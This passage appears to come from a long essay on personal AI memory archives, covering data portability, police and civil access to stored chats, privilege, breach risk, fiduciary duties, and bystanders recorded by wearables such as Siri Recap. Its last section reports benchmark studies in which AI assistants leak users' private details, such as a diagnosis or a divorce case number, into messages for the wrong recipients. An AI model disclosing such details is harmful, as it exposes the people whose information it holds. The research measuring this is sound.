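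### The cost of leaving

A user who dislikes the new terms can move to another assistant, but the archive makes this harder. After two years, it may contain which medicines the user's father takes, how the user likes reports written, and what went wrong on the last holiday. With a competitor's assistant, the user has to build up these records again. The larger the archive, the more work it takes to switch, so a user may stay with a provider whose model is worse or whose terms are less attractive.

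The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects knowledge of the individual to become the main source of advantage in personal AI, because it will remain scarce as capable models become common. The Lab argues that the companies best placed to collect this knowledge also gain the most from keeping it in their own systems. It warns that schools and clinics could have to rent access to information about their own students and patients.

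The same competition gives companies a reason to help people leave rival assistants, as Google does with its tool for importing memories. Gemini gives the user a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which replies with a summary of what it has stored. In the demonstration that Gaertner discusses, the user then pastes this summary into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". Users can also upload a .zip file of their old chats, which record the episodes behind the summary.

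Neither transfer is complete. The old assistant writes the summary and may leave out much of what it has stored, and ChatGPT's exported files no longer seem to include its memory entries. Both transfers only copy the data, so the old company keeps the original until the user deletes it. Google treats imported material like other Gemini activity, which it may use for training. Even if a user had opted out of training at the old company, Google could therefore train its models on the same conversations.

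The law helps users take their data to another company, but it mostly covers what they have said rather than what software has concluded about them. Article 20 of the GDPR entitles people to receive data they have "provided" to a company in a common, machine-readable format, and to have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. The right covers automated processing that rests on consent or a contract, and Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in Europe. In guidance from 2017, European regulators took "provided" to include data observed from a person's activity, such as the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but not conclusions the company draws from it. A user who asked an assistant for bands like Nirvana could therefore demand a portable copy of that request, but not necessarily of the assistant's note that the user likes Nirvana.

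The GDPR's separate rights to see and correct personal data do cover such notes. Loomba and Leong add that California's privacy law expressly counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, and gives consumers a right to correct the information a company holds about them. But neither law requires a competing assistant to accept an old archive or interpret it properly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab considers portability rights largely unrealised for this reason, and wants a common format that separates users' own statements from software's inferences.

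A company can also transfer an archive to a new holder that the user did not choose. OpenAI's policy allows it to transfer personal data "along with other assets" in a sale or bankruptcy. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data passed to a non-profit organisation led by its co-founder. Customers could delete their data beforehand, but they could not choose the buyer.

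### When the police ask the company

Moving the archive to a company also changes the legal rules for obtaining it. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to take a disk kept at home, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause. Since 2014, they have also generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested.

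The Supreme Court took a different view of records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it allowed the government to use a depositor's cheques and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the numbers a telephone subscriber had dialled. The Court reasoned that people who voluntarily give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would remove the Fourth Amendment's protection from the whole archive once a company held it.

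The Court first limited the doctrine for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The majority found these records far more revealing than a list of phone numbers. It also found that people do not really choose to share them, because carrying a phone is part of modern life and the phone generates the records automatically.

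The limit now applies to records closer to an assistant's archive. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a man who had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 obtained a warrant for Google's Location History, a log of where a phone has been, usually updated every two minutes. Google first supplied anonymous records for 19 users who were within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. It then supplied longer records for nine of them and the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

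Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, although Google held the records and the police took only about two hours of them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, described the log as "a personal journal of a user's movements". She compared it to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. The justices left the validity of the warrant to a lower court.

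A conversation about someone's marriage or health seems to fit Kagan's description at least as well as a list of places does. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will tend to protect material more when its users treat it as their own and when it reveals more about them. This is a law firm's forecast. The Court ruled only on location, and *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's reasoning could reach search histories and shopping records, which he considers well within the third-party doctrine. A 1986 statute already requires a warrant for much stored content, but Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind, and how it applies to conversations with software is less certain.

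If WilmerHale's prediction is right, police investigating a known person will need a warrant wherever the archive is stored. But a central store still lets them start with an event and search for everyone connected with it. Google received 982 geofence warrants, the kind used against Chatrie, in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. An equivalent for assistants would be an order to name every user who had asked about a certain poison or address.

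Google's change to Location History is strong evidence that it matters who holds an archive. In July 2025 Google moved the data from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. More than 500 million people had turned the feature on, and police could not search all their phones to find out who had been near a bank. The records stayed much the same, but moving them made this form of surveillance impractical.

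### When a court stops the company from deleting

The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a private party in a lawsuit from seeking records, because it restrains only the government. When The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now it had to keep them, even though the users who had deleted them had nothing to do with the dispute. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements with OpenAI meant that it kept no logs.

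OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it kept the ones it had already saved under the order. The publishers had asked for a sample of 20 million conversations. In November 2025 Wang told OpenAI to hand over the sample with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) quotes part of Stein's order to support the view that AI users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a company that keeps them in the normal course of its business.

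This closely resembles the reasoning of the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court declined to apply to Location History six months later in *Chatrie*. That ruling would not have decided the publishers' request, which did not come from the police, but it weakens the general claim that people give up their privacy by using an online service.

If the same users had kept their conversations only on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no logs to save. The publishers would have had to seek the conversations from individual users, who could have objected for themselves. But people who keep their own records are not always free to delete them, because anyone who is being sued, or expects to be, generally has to keep relevant evidence and can face penalties for destroying it.

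### Notes for a lawyer

In *Heppner*, the provider's terms mattered even though nobody asked the provider for anything. Federal prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, but before his arrest, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, which he later gave to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home with a warrant, and his lawyers argued they were privileged. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, thought no American court had decided such a question before.

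Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed on at least two of these points:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time told users that it collected their conversations, used such data for training, and might disclose it to third parties, including government authorities.
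- Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. Rakoff considered this a closer question, because Heppner said that he meant to talk to his lawyers.

Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Heppner had acted on his own initiative, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he made them.

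Rakoff's second finding depends on where the model ran. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client writes to show a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Anthropic. A client who drafted the same reports with a model running on a home computer would have shared them with nobody, and would have a better argument. Someone who keeps an archive at home but uses a company's model might lose that advantage, because the software sends the company extracts from the archive with each question.

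The ruling leaves open whether some uses are protected. Rakoff suggested that privilege might apply if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, much as it can when an accountant helps a lawyer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that business products with promises of confidentiality may also be treated differently. It pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a 2026 ruling that protected AI-assisted work product in a civil suit. Warner was representing herself, and the federal work-product rule for civil cases covers documents that a party or the party's lawyer prepares. So using an assistant does not in itself forfeit all protection, but users cannot assume that a chat is as private as a consultation with a lawyer.

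### The same demand at home

The FBI took Heppner's documents from his own house, so keeping an archive at home does not put it beyond the law. It does change who receives the demand and usually whether the owner finds out in time to respond. Heppner knew about the search, so his lawyers could identify the documents, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until Rakoff had ruled. When police go to a provider, a court can order the provider not to tell the user. OpenAI may also share data with the authorities without a legal order, for example if it decides that a user has broken the law or its terms. A user who learns of the disclosure months later has lost the chance to claim privilege before it happens.

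Encryption also means that the police may seize a disk they cannot read. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case, but American courts disagree about whether this covers unlocking a device. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2019 that a suspect did not have to reveal his password, while New Jersey's ruled in 2020 that prosecutors could demand passcodes. Federal appeals courts have also disagreed about thumbprints. One ruled in 2024 that police could use a suspect's thumb to unlock his phone, but another ruled in January 2025 that forcing a man to unlock his phone this way had violated his rights. An owner's choice between a fingerprint and a PIN, as in Recall, may therefore have legal consequences in some places.

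If a provider cannot read an archive, as Apple cannot read Siri Recap's stored summaries, the police can still obtain the encrypted files from the company. To get the contents, they must go to the owner or the owner's devices.

Custody matters less in a civil suit between the owner and somebody else. Under the federal rules, each side can request relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". That generally includes files a person has a right to download from an online account, so an opponent in a business dispute could request the same conversations from the owner whether the owner or a company stores them. A judge may limit the request or keep the material confidential, but the owner cannot refuse just because the record is personal.

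### One large store or many small ones

The risk of theft also changes when a company holds the archive. Suppose a million people keep their archives at home, and each has a 1% chance of losing theirs to an intruder in a given year. Intruders would steal about 10,000 archives a year. Now suppose one company holds all million archives and has a 0.1% annual chance of a breach that exposes everything. The average loss would be only 1,000 archives a year. Most years would bring no loss, but one year in a thousand would expose a million people at once.

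The comparison depends on these percentages, which are invented. Over ten years, each person's risk would be about 10% at home and 1% with the company, so an individual might sensibly choose the company. A regulator might still worry, because that choice, made by everyone, would replace a steady number of separate thefts with a small chance of a disaster in which criminals or a foreign government could search a million lives for debts, affairs and diagnoses.

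A larger store attracts more capable attackers, so the company's risk is likely to rise as it gains customers. Home archives are also less independent than the calculation assumes. If a million people use the same software, one flaw in it can expose many of their archives, and an attacker can automate the break-ins.

In March 2023, a fault in software that ChatGPT used let some people see the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. ChatGPT did not yet have saved memories. A similar fault in its memory today could expose a summary of a person's life, which would be far easier to exploit than a list of conversation titles.

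### The case for leaving it with the provider

For many people, a provider is probably still the safer place to keep the archive, because it has the security staff and backups that most households lack. A customer whose laptop is destroyed can sign in on another one and find everything there. If the laptop had held the only copy, the customer would have lost the memory aid that Bush had in mind.

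Ease of use also favors letting a company hold the archive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that people have been slow to adopt personal data stores such as Solid, partly because they are troublesome to run, and that systems don't spread widely if users have to keep adding their own data. A personal archive can't protect or help someone who never sets it up. Providers can also serve people who couldn't afford the hardware to run a local model. OpenAI defends its ads on these grounds, saying they pay for free access.

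A provider may resist demands better than its customers could. In *Chatrie*, the police at first sought further data and account details for all 19 users. According to WilmerHale, they narrowed the second step to nine users only because Google insisted. Few of those users could have contested the request themselves, and they did not know about it because the records were still anonymous. But they would not have needed Google to defend them if it had not held their records.

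These advantages show that a provider can be a good custodian, but it still matters who holds the archive. The same provider can put the archive to new uses, make it hard to leave, and comply with demands for records without the owner's knowledge. If the company keeps the archive, the only remaining way to preserve the premise is to change what the company owes its users.

### A duty of loyalty

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as information fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in another person's interests. Clients have to reveal sensitive information to get professional help, and they usually lack the knowledge to check what the professional does with it, so the law imposes duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Balkin argued that users depend on online companies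 in much the same way. American companies often claim a constitutional free-speech right to use and disclose data, and Balkin used the comparison to answer that objection, since a doctor who sells a patient's secrets cannot rely on such a right.

Balkin wanted to impose only some professional duties on online companies. He accepted that they could make money from data, including through advertising, so long as they did not betray the trust of the people who supplied it. This duty might forbid an assistant's provider from using a memory of someone's gambling to sell them bets, or from deliberately making an archive hard to move. It would apply to uses that the privacy policy had not anticipated, which is an advantage over rules that list forbidden practices.

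Lina Khan and David Pozen rejected the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of most large American companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that these directors cannot also be strongly loyal to users if profits depend on holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. They thought a duty weak enough to permit that business model would change little, and that it might give the companies a flattering label and distract legislators from stronger remedies, such as limits on targeted advertising or company size. Balkin replied that a company's duty to its shareholders never entitles it to break the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

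The objection is stronger for some assistants than for others. Khan and Pozen wrote mainly about companies such as Facebook, whose users did not pay. A subscriber who pays for an assistant to manage their correspondence is closer to a client, and the provider can earn its money by serving them well. An assistant that carries ads still has the conflict of interest, and even a paid provider benefits from making its customers reluctant to leave.

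A duty of loyalty also would not create the legal privilege that Heppner wanted. Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests that conversations with AI deserve protection "similar in spirit to privileged professional communications", but Rakoff found no such protection in existing law. Recognised privileges, he wrote, require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can be disciplined. No such relationship "exists, or could exist, between an AI user and a platform".

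Legislators could create a privilege without such a relationship, but they would have to decide what evidence courts should do without. Fiduciary duties alone would not create one. Accountants can owe their clients such duties, yet federal law recognises no general accountant-client privilege. A provider with such duties would still have to hand over whatever it could read if it received a valid warrant. It could protect its users only by holding less of their data beforehand, as Google did when it moved Location History onto users' phones.

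## People recorded in someone else's archive

Hodges and colleagues remarked that many of the people SenseCam photographed were probably unaware of it. The wearer had chosen to use the camera and could switch it off, but a colleague across the desk had no such choice. The fifth premise of the case for the memex is that an archive's drawbacks affect only its owner, so only the owner has to agree to it. This premise is hard to defend when the archive comes from a camera or microphone that the owner wears around other people.

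Bush expected the memex to hold its owner's communications, which would include letters from other people. People who write letters choose their words, know who will receive them, and expect the recipient to be able to keep them. But a *bystander*, meaning a person recorded in someone else's archive, may not know that the record exists. Strengthening the owner's control can make the bystander's position worse. If only the owner has the keys, nobody else, including the bystander, can read, correct or delete the entry about the bystander.

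### Wearers and bystanders before AI

In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers Using Wearable Cameras* (2014), Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues had 36 people wear an automatic camera for a week and then go through the pictures. The wearers worried about the privacy of the people around them, but reported almost no objections from those people. Some preferred to stop the camera on the spot because reviewing every picture later was burdensome. The researchers also analysed the pictures and found many moments that nobody would have photographed on purpose.

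The lack of objections could mean that bystanders did not mind, or that they did not notice. Studies of Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, make the second plausible. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) reports that bystanders reacted to Glass with curiosity, discomfort and resistance, often because they could not tell whether it was recording. More recent research on camera glasses found that wearers also feel uncomfortable recording near strangers and are unsure when it is acceptable. In all of this work, bystanders depended largely on the wearer's tact.

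### A weekend with Siri Recap

Siri Recap, the Apple Watch feature that summarises nearby conversation, is the current hard case because Apple designed it with bystanders in mind. The journalist Joseph Cox tested the beta version over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, set to listen all day. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes his chat with a barista who did not know the watch was listening. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included the barista's method of getting a video game more cheaply.

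Cox then sat in a corner and typed. The watch went on to summarise the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard any of these details. At home, the watch had picked up a therapy session that his partner was having and, from a different room, fragments of one of his partner's phone conversations. His partner read the session summary and said it was inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026).

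One reporter tested unfinished software for a few days on its most intrusive setting, so the results cannot show how often this would happen in normal use. But a second journalist had similar trouble. In IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), she says she accidentally captured private conversations because the feature stays on until she turns it off. One summary of a talk with her husband got an important health detail wrong.

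### What Apple's protections do for the person recorded

Apple lists several measures to protect people nearby. They apply to Siri Recap and to Live Rewind, which shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text.

Because the devices delete the audio, nobody can play a bystander's voice to someone else. But if the summary misrepresents a bystander, they have no recording to disprove it with. Cox's partner, for example, could only contradict the account of the therapy session.

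The summaries do not label speakers. This helps a stranger in a café, because the wearer may never learn whose girlfriend the conversation was about, but it does much less for people the wearer knows. If the wearer shares a flat with one other person and the watch summarises a therapy session the wearer did not attend, the wearer can easily work out whose it was. A summary may include any name someone says aloud. It can also attribute one person's story to another, as when Siri wrongly identified IT Brief's tester as the producer of a musical in Los Angeles after her friend had talked about an acquaintance. The same mistake in a story about an arrest or an affair could do some damage.

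Apple's filter is meant to leave out financial data, government identity numbers, passwords and some other identifiers. It would help someone at the next table who reads out a card number. Apple does not list health or relationships among the omitted categories, although many people would mind a stranger hearing about their therapy more than learning their bank's name. The summary that Cox's partner read included details of the therapy session.

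Apple also says that the software prioritises conversations in which the wearer takes part, using signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are. Bot Mutiny reports that when asked about the strangers in the café, Apple repeated lines from its website, including that the watch will summarise a lecturer in an otherwise quiet room. This may explain what happened in the café, since a wearer who is typing is not in a conversation and the most audible one is between other people.

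A stricter rule would be to summarise a conversation only if the wearer speaks in it. That would have excluded the strangers and the therapy session, but not the barista's chat with Cox. The software would have to recognise the wearer's voice, and voice recognition raises its own consent problems. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) describes lawsuits in Illinois that accuse Fireflies.ai, a note-taking company, of making voiceprints of meeting participants without their consent.

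When the wearer presses the watch's crown twice to use Live Rewind, the watch alerts people nearby with an animation and a chime that plays even in silent mode. By then, the bystanders have already said the words that appear on the screen. In Cox's test, people in mid-conversation sometimes couldn't hear the chime. Pixel Envy's *Live Rewind Is a Creepy Part of Apple’s Audio Intelligence Suite* doubts that a chime would reassure anyone whose exact words the wearer had just read back.

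Siri Recap, which can run all day, gives bystanders no signal. The watch notifies only the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops. A recording light like the one on some smart glasses would help, though perhaps only a little. In the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI wearables want to remember everything*, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the center, points out that such lights are small and that not everyone knows what they mean.

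Finally, Apple asks wearers to be considerate where conversations might be private or sensitive. IT Brief's tester usually asks people for consent before recording them, but found Siri Recap harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. Bystanders who find out can object only through the wearer. Fortuna concludes that the design protects the wearer's data but gives bystanders no way to consent. Because the summaries are end-to-end encrypted, Apple cannot read them, so it cannot find and delete an entry at a bystander's request.

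Bystanders are not necessarily better off when a company can read the archive. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that, on some plans, the meeting assistant Granola uses anonymised meeting data by default to improve its models. A customer can opt out, but the other people in the meeting cannot unless they also have accounts.

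### Whose consent the law requires

In the United States, the legality of recording a conversation often depends on whether enough of the people in it consented. Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012) explains that under federal law it is a crime to use a machine to capture other people's communications without court approval, unless one of the parties has consented beforehand, an exception known as one-party consent. Someone wearing a recording device can be the consenting party, so federal law generally allows the wearer to record a chat with a barista without telling the barista. Under the U.S. Code, the exception does not apply if the wearer's purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as blackmail.

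One-party consent does not help a wearer who records two other people's conversation without either's consent. Whether the federal ban applies then depends partly on the setting, because it covers spoken conversation only when the speakers can reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it. People talking across a café counter may have no such expectation, but a client talking to a therapist behind a closed door does. The ban also requires intent, so a wearer who forgot that the watch was on might have a defence. But when Apple announced the features, the computer scientist Matt Blaze (2026) warned that the federal statute could make it unlawful to leave such a device unattended.

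California and a number of other states require the consent of all parties to record a conversation. *Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024) applies this rule to any "confidential communication", in person or by telephone. According to a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which advises journalists, the law excludes conversations in public places. The rule may therefore do little to protect customers in a café, though it matters a good deal in a home or a doctor's office.

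Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*, reported on December 7 that New Hampshire's justice department is reviewing the watch's listening features and has contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office invited consumers to file complaints. For now, the people who wear the watch are responsible for complying with state rules (AppleInsider, *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence*, 2026), and they may wear it into a state where the rule is different.

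### Whether a summary counts as a recording

Apple says its features do not create audio recordings, but the law is not limited to recordings that somebody keeps. Federal law defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through a device, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"*, and this wording does not require storage. California's statute forbids using a device to "eavesdrop upon or record". Weinstein (2026) argues in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature* that a watch that listens to a conversation could be eavesdropping even if it keeps no sound.

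The closest case concerns Granola, which transcribes online meetings from the user's own computer and says that it does not save audio. Unlike some competitors, it does not add a visible bot to the meeting. The plaintiffs who sued in July 2026 quote its advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects the federal claim to be difficult to win, because the customer who turned Granola on had consented. Federal law makes an exception to consent when the interception is meant to further a crime or civil wrong, but this may not apply, since the federal appeals court for the region requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself. The plaintiffs also have claims under California law, which requires everyone in the conversation to consent.

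In August 2026 a court let similar claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose software records and transcribes meetings. Otter argued that it was only a tool of the customer who had invited it. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own products, and so might itself be an eavesdropper. Holland & Knight (2026) report another ruling in which an outside company's undisclosed AI analysis of conversations was enough to support such a claim. Both courts decided only that the plaintiffs could continue.

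If later courts also focus on what the company does with the conversations, Apple will be in a stronger position than Otter. Apple says that its servers keep nothing and that it does not train its models on the data. The legal risk would then fall mainly on the wearer, who turned the feature on.

### Europe's household exemption

The GDPR can require anyone who handles other people's data to have a legal ground for doing so, tell those people about it, and answer their requests to see or delete the data. But it does not apply to an individual engaged in "a purely personal or household activity", so people can keep an address book or a family album without notifying everyone in it. The exemption does not extend to the company that provides the software, which may still have duties to the people recorded if it processes their data.

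The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues, including one woman's foot injury, on a public web page. *Ryneš* (2014) concerned a Czech man who had mounted a camera on his house after attacks on it, and the camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court held that monitoring a public space this way was not purely personal, although the man's interest in protecting his family might still justify it.

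By analogy, a wearer who saves summaries of conversations in cafés and on trains probably falls outside the exemption, and so does one who publishes them. An owner who records only relatives in the living room is more likely to qualify for it. No ruling of the Court settles how the exemption applies to a wrist-worn assistant. Apple is not offering Siri Recap in the EU at first. National law may also forbid conduct the GDPR does not regulate. Germany's criminal code, for example, punishes people who use a listening device to hear private speech not meant for them.

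### The right to remember

Defenders of these devices can reply that nobody needs permission to remember. The barista spoke to Cox knowing that Cox could repeat the story to a friend or write it in a diary. Apple compares its summaries to notes a person might jot down after a conversation. If someone with a good memory may do these things, it seems unfair to deny a device to someone whose memory or hearing is poor. A rule requiring every bystander's consent would have made Mrs B's camera almost unusable outside her home.

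This is a good argument about conversations the wearer takes part in. It does not cover the barista's talk with his other customers, because Cox could not have remembered or written down what he had not heard. The phone call in another room is an even clearer case, since a microphone records without the owner's attention, which ordinary memory and note-taking require.

A searchable record also allows uses that memory does not. Suppose a woman mentions to her brother, over two years, that she slept badly, changed her medication, argued with her manager and cancelled a holiday. He would probably forget most of it. If he keeps summaries of their conversations, an assistant can retrieve all four remarks in seconds and suggest that she is having a breakdown. She chose to tell him each thing, but had no reason to expect that he or his software would put them together.

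The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as *contextual integrity* explains what has gone wrong here. On this view, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to write things down, and a customer expects others in the queue to overhear an order, but neither the customer nor the sister expects a permanent, searchable record. Norms can change, and a new practice may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better, so someone who wants to record family conversations would have to explain how recording them helps the family.

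Sharing a record also differs from passing on gossip. The owner of Bush's memex could photograph a whole trail for a friend, and the wearer of a watch can export a summary just as easily. People who hear gossip usually know the speaker may have misremembered it. A dated summary looks more reliable, even when the person who was there says it is wrong, as with the therapy session.

Recording becomes harder to avoid as more people wear the devices. If one adult in twenty wore a watch that listens all day, a person who came within earshot of 30 randomly chosen adults would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of encountering at least one who was recording. These figures are invented, but they show why asking each wearer to stop is impractical. Anyone who wanted to stay out of the recordings would have to watch what they said nearly everywhere. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara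 University, told IT Brief's tester that interactions would change if everybody worried about somebody "wearing a wire at all times".

These differences are a stronger objection to some features than to others. Live Rewind shows only the last 15 seconds, and the text disappears shortly after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. For someone who is hard of hearing, using it is close to asking a friend to repeat a sentence. Siri Recap is much less like ordinary hearing, but only Live Rewind makes a sound.

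### Secret recording at home

Ma and colleagues found that members of the public had already thought about using such devices against people close to them. The researchers studied reactions to the Looki L1, a wearable camera that records short clips when it detects a change in the wearer's surroundings. AI turns the clips into daily summaries and an archive that the wearer can query. Between August and December 2025, they collected 5,053 comments about the device from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese. They used software to group the comments in each language by topic, and read a sample from each group to identify themes.

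Commenters in both languages compared the camera to dystopian fiction, worried about recording people without consent, and saw its value for people with dementia. Some thought privacy was already lost. Commenters writing in English more often saw the camera as an "evidence machine" that would settle disputes with partners, friends or colleagues. "The amount of arguments I could win," one person wrote. Chinese commenters more often worried about employers and the state. The study covers one product, and people who comment on a gadget online are not a representative sample. Ma and colleagues also do not report how common each theme was.

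Someone whose partner makes threats and later denies them may badly need a record of what was said, and California allows a party to a conversation to record it secretly to gather evidence of domestic violence. But a controlling partner can use the same device. A watch scheduled to listen whenever its wearer is at home could summarise the other person's calls to a sister, a doctor or a lawyer, and nothing about the watch would alert that person. Apple does not offer the feature to anyone under 18, but a parent's watch could still summarise a teenager's conversations.

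Apple's protections work out badly for someone whose controlling partner uses Siri Recap. It keeps summaries of conversations but not the exact words or the speaker's voice, which a victim would want in order to prove a threat. The gist is enough for the partner to learn whether the victim is planning to leave. The partner also holds the summaries, encrypted so that nobody else can find them.

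## What happens when the assistant acts on the archive

The sixth premise, that the archive supplies items only when consulted, relies on a pause between finding an item and using it. The owner of a memex reads a page before deciding what to do with it, but an assistant removes most of this pause. It selects items the owner did not ask for, and those items change its reply. If the assistant can send email or spend money, it may act on them before the owner has seen them.

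An assistant that acts on the archive can pass a true memory to the wrong person, rely on a false memory planted by a stranger, or use what it knows about its owner to flatter them. Each of these can happen whether the archive is on a disk at home or on a company's server.

### A diagnosis in an email to a manager

Suppose an employee asks her assistant whether her new antidepressant could be making her drowsy in the mornings, and the assistant records that she takes it. Three weeks later she tells it to email her manager and move a nine o'clock meeting to the afternoon. In the email, the assistant explains that her antidepressant makes mornings difficult.

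Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes a flow of information by five features: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. In the employee's case, the information is the same in both conversations, but the recipient has changed from a tool she consulted for advice to a person who decides on her promotion. The terms have changed too, because she raised the subject to get help with a side effect and never agreed to its use as an excuse.

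If she had asked the assistant to request later working hours from the company's occupational health service, it might have needed to include the same sentence. Neither a rule that keeps all health information secret nor one that allows sharing whatever she has already disclosed would work in both cases, so the assistant has to judge each message by its recipient and purpose.

### How often models misjudge the setting

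*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement using ten invented people. Each had about 147 personal details, drawn from events such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity and covering nine areas, including health, money and legal trouble. For each person, a model wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. Each time, it received all the person's details in the format ChatGPT used for memories in September 2025.

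The researchers had GPT-5 decide which details belonged in each message by answering as three kinds of people: one who guards privacy closely, one who weighs it against convenience, and one who cares little about it. They kept a label only when all three agreed, so the test covers clear cases. On average, about seven details belonged in a message and about 84 did not.

Each model wrote every message five times. Its violation score is the share of details it revealed at least once in a message where they did not belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary details its messages included.

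| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These scores are cumulative, so they are much higher than the risk in any one email. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6%, or about 14 of a person's 147, after 40. Writing each message five times brought the total to 25%. A cumulative score can only rise, but it does reflect the exposure of someone who uses an assistant every day. The repeated versions also leaked different details, so an owner who checks one draft learns little about what the next will reveal.

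The models often chose the right subject but included too many details about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial details the office needed, but its violation score for other financial details was 14%. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B disclosed a divorce case number to a human resources department and a suspended nursing licence to a landlord. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before it wrote reduced violations and left the messages almost as complete.

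The people and their secrets are invented, and a model supplied the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also notes that much of the released data is unlabeled, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, connecting it to five memory systems in turn. The model leaked something private in 3% of 729 tasks without memory and in 58% to 72% of them with memory. Memory also made its messages much more useful. A judge rated 75% to 95% of them as good, compared with 34% without memory. But only 23% to 31% of the messages with memory were both good and free of leaks, slightly fewer than the 33% without memory.

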